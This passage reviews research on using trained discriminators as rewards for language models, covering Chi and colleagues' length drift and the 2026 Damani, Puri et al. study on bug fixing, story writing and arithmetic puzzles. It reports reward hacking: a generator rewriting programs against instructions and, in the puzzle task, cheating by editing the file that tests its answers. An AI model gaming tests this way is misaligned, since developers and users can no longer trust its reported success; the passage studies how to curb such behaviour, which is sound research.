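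Chi and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator has to keep learning. They trained one on a student's output, froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 training steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, much longer than the teacher's. When they kept updating the discriminator, training ran for thousands of steps without this problem. This supports the argument that retraining can remove the reward for a shallow cue.

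The reported scores may still be somewhat inflated. For each experiment, Chi and colleagues chose the saved version with the highest GPT-4o score among those with an acceptable answer length. Choosing the best of many versions raises the score by luck alone, although they did the same for copying. The need for a length limit also suggests that the answers of some versions drifted in length. A follow-up, *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), argues that when a discriminator replaces the teacher's own feedback, the main difficulty becomes turning the discriminator's scores into a training signal.

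### Human text as the standard in 2026

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, returned to human text and separated the discriminator's contribution from that of a direct measure of success. Their full method multiplies two rewards:

reward = (1 if the output passes a check, otherwise 0) × D

D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the output. The researchers retrained the discriminator throughout, and also trained generators on each part alone.

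The first task was to fix faulty Python programs, which were checked with unit tests. When the tests alone provided the reward, the generator learned to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. With the discriminator alone, it made small edits like those of human programmers, but its accuracy did not improve. The combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. Damani and colleagues reason that small edits are directly visible in the human examples, while correctness is only implicit. If the discriminator had learned to recognise correct programs, training on its score alone would have raised accuracy.

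In the second task, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote stories for prompts from Reddit. For the check, a language model compared each story with a human one on the same prompt. GPT-5.5, which took no part in the training, made the final comparisons. The discriminator's reward alone marginally raised the share of comparisons the Llama model won, while the combined reward raised it from 2% to 22%.

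Training on the judge's verdict alone produced slightly more wins than combining it with the discriminator, but a much narrower style. More than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones, and 30% were overwritten. Training on the judge's preference raised the stories' rated quality but made them less like human writing. Adding the discriminator preserved most of the gain and much more of the human variety.

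In the story experiment, the discriminator also relied on a shallow cue during training. When it read the full stories, it relied heavily on their length. The generator's stories swung between longer and shorter, and its reward from the judge was lower, so retraining the discriminator didn't remove the cue. Plausibly, each update penalised whichever length the generator had just adopted.

For their main results, Damani and colleagues instead gave the discriminator another model's short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, deliberately leaving out length and formatting. Training was steadier and the judge's reward was higher. But the marginal gain from the discriminator alone also came from this version, so hiding the shallow cues was not enough to make its score a good reward for story quality. No human readers rated the stories, which leaves some doubt about both results.

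A third task shows that an easily detected cue can be what a developer wants to penalise. The generator had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could also cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. The examples to imitate came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them involved cheating. With the test result as the only reward, the cheating rate stayed above 96%, even when Damani and colleagues penalised the generator for moving away from its starting point. Adding the discriminator reduced the rate to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. Cheating increased briefly around step 30, presumably because the discriminator hadn't yet learned to recognise it. Training with the discriminator alone also kept cheating rare, but the generator didn't learn to solve the puzzles.
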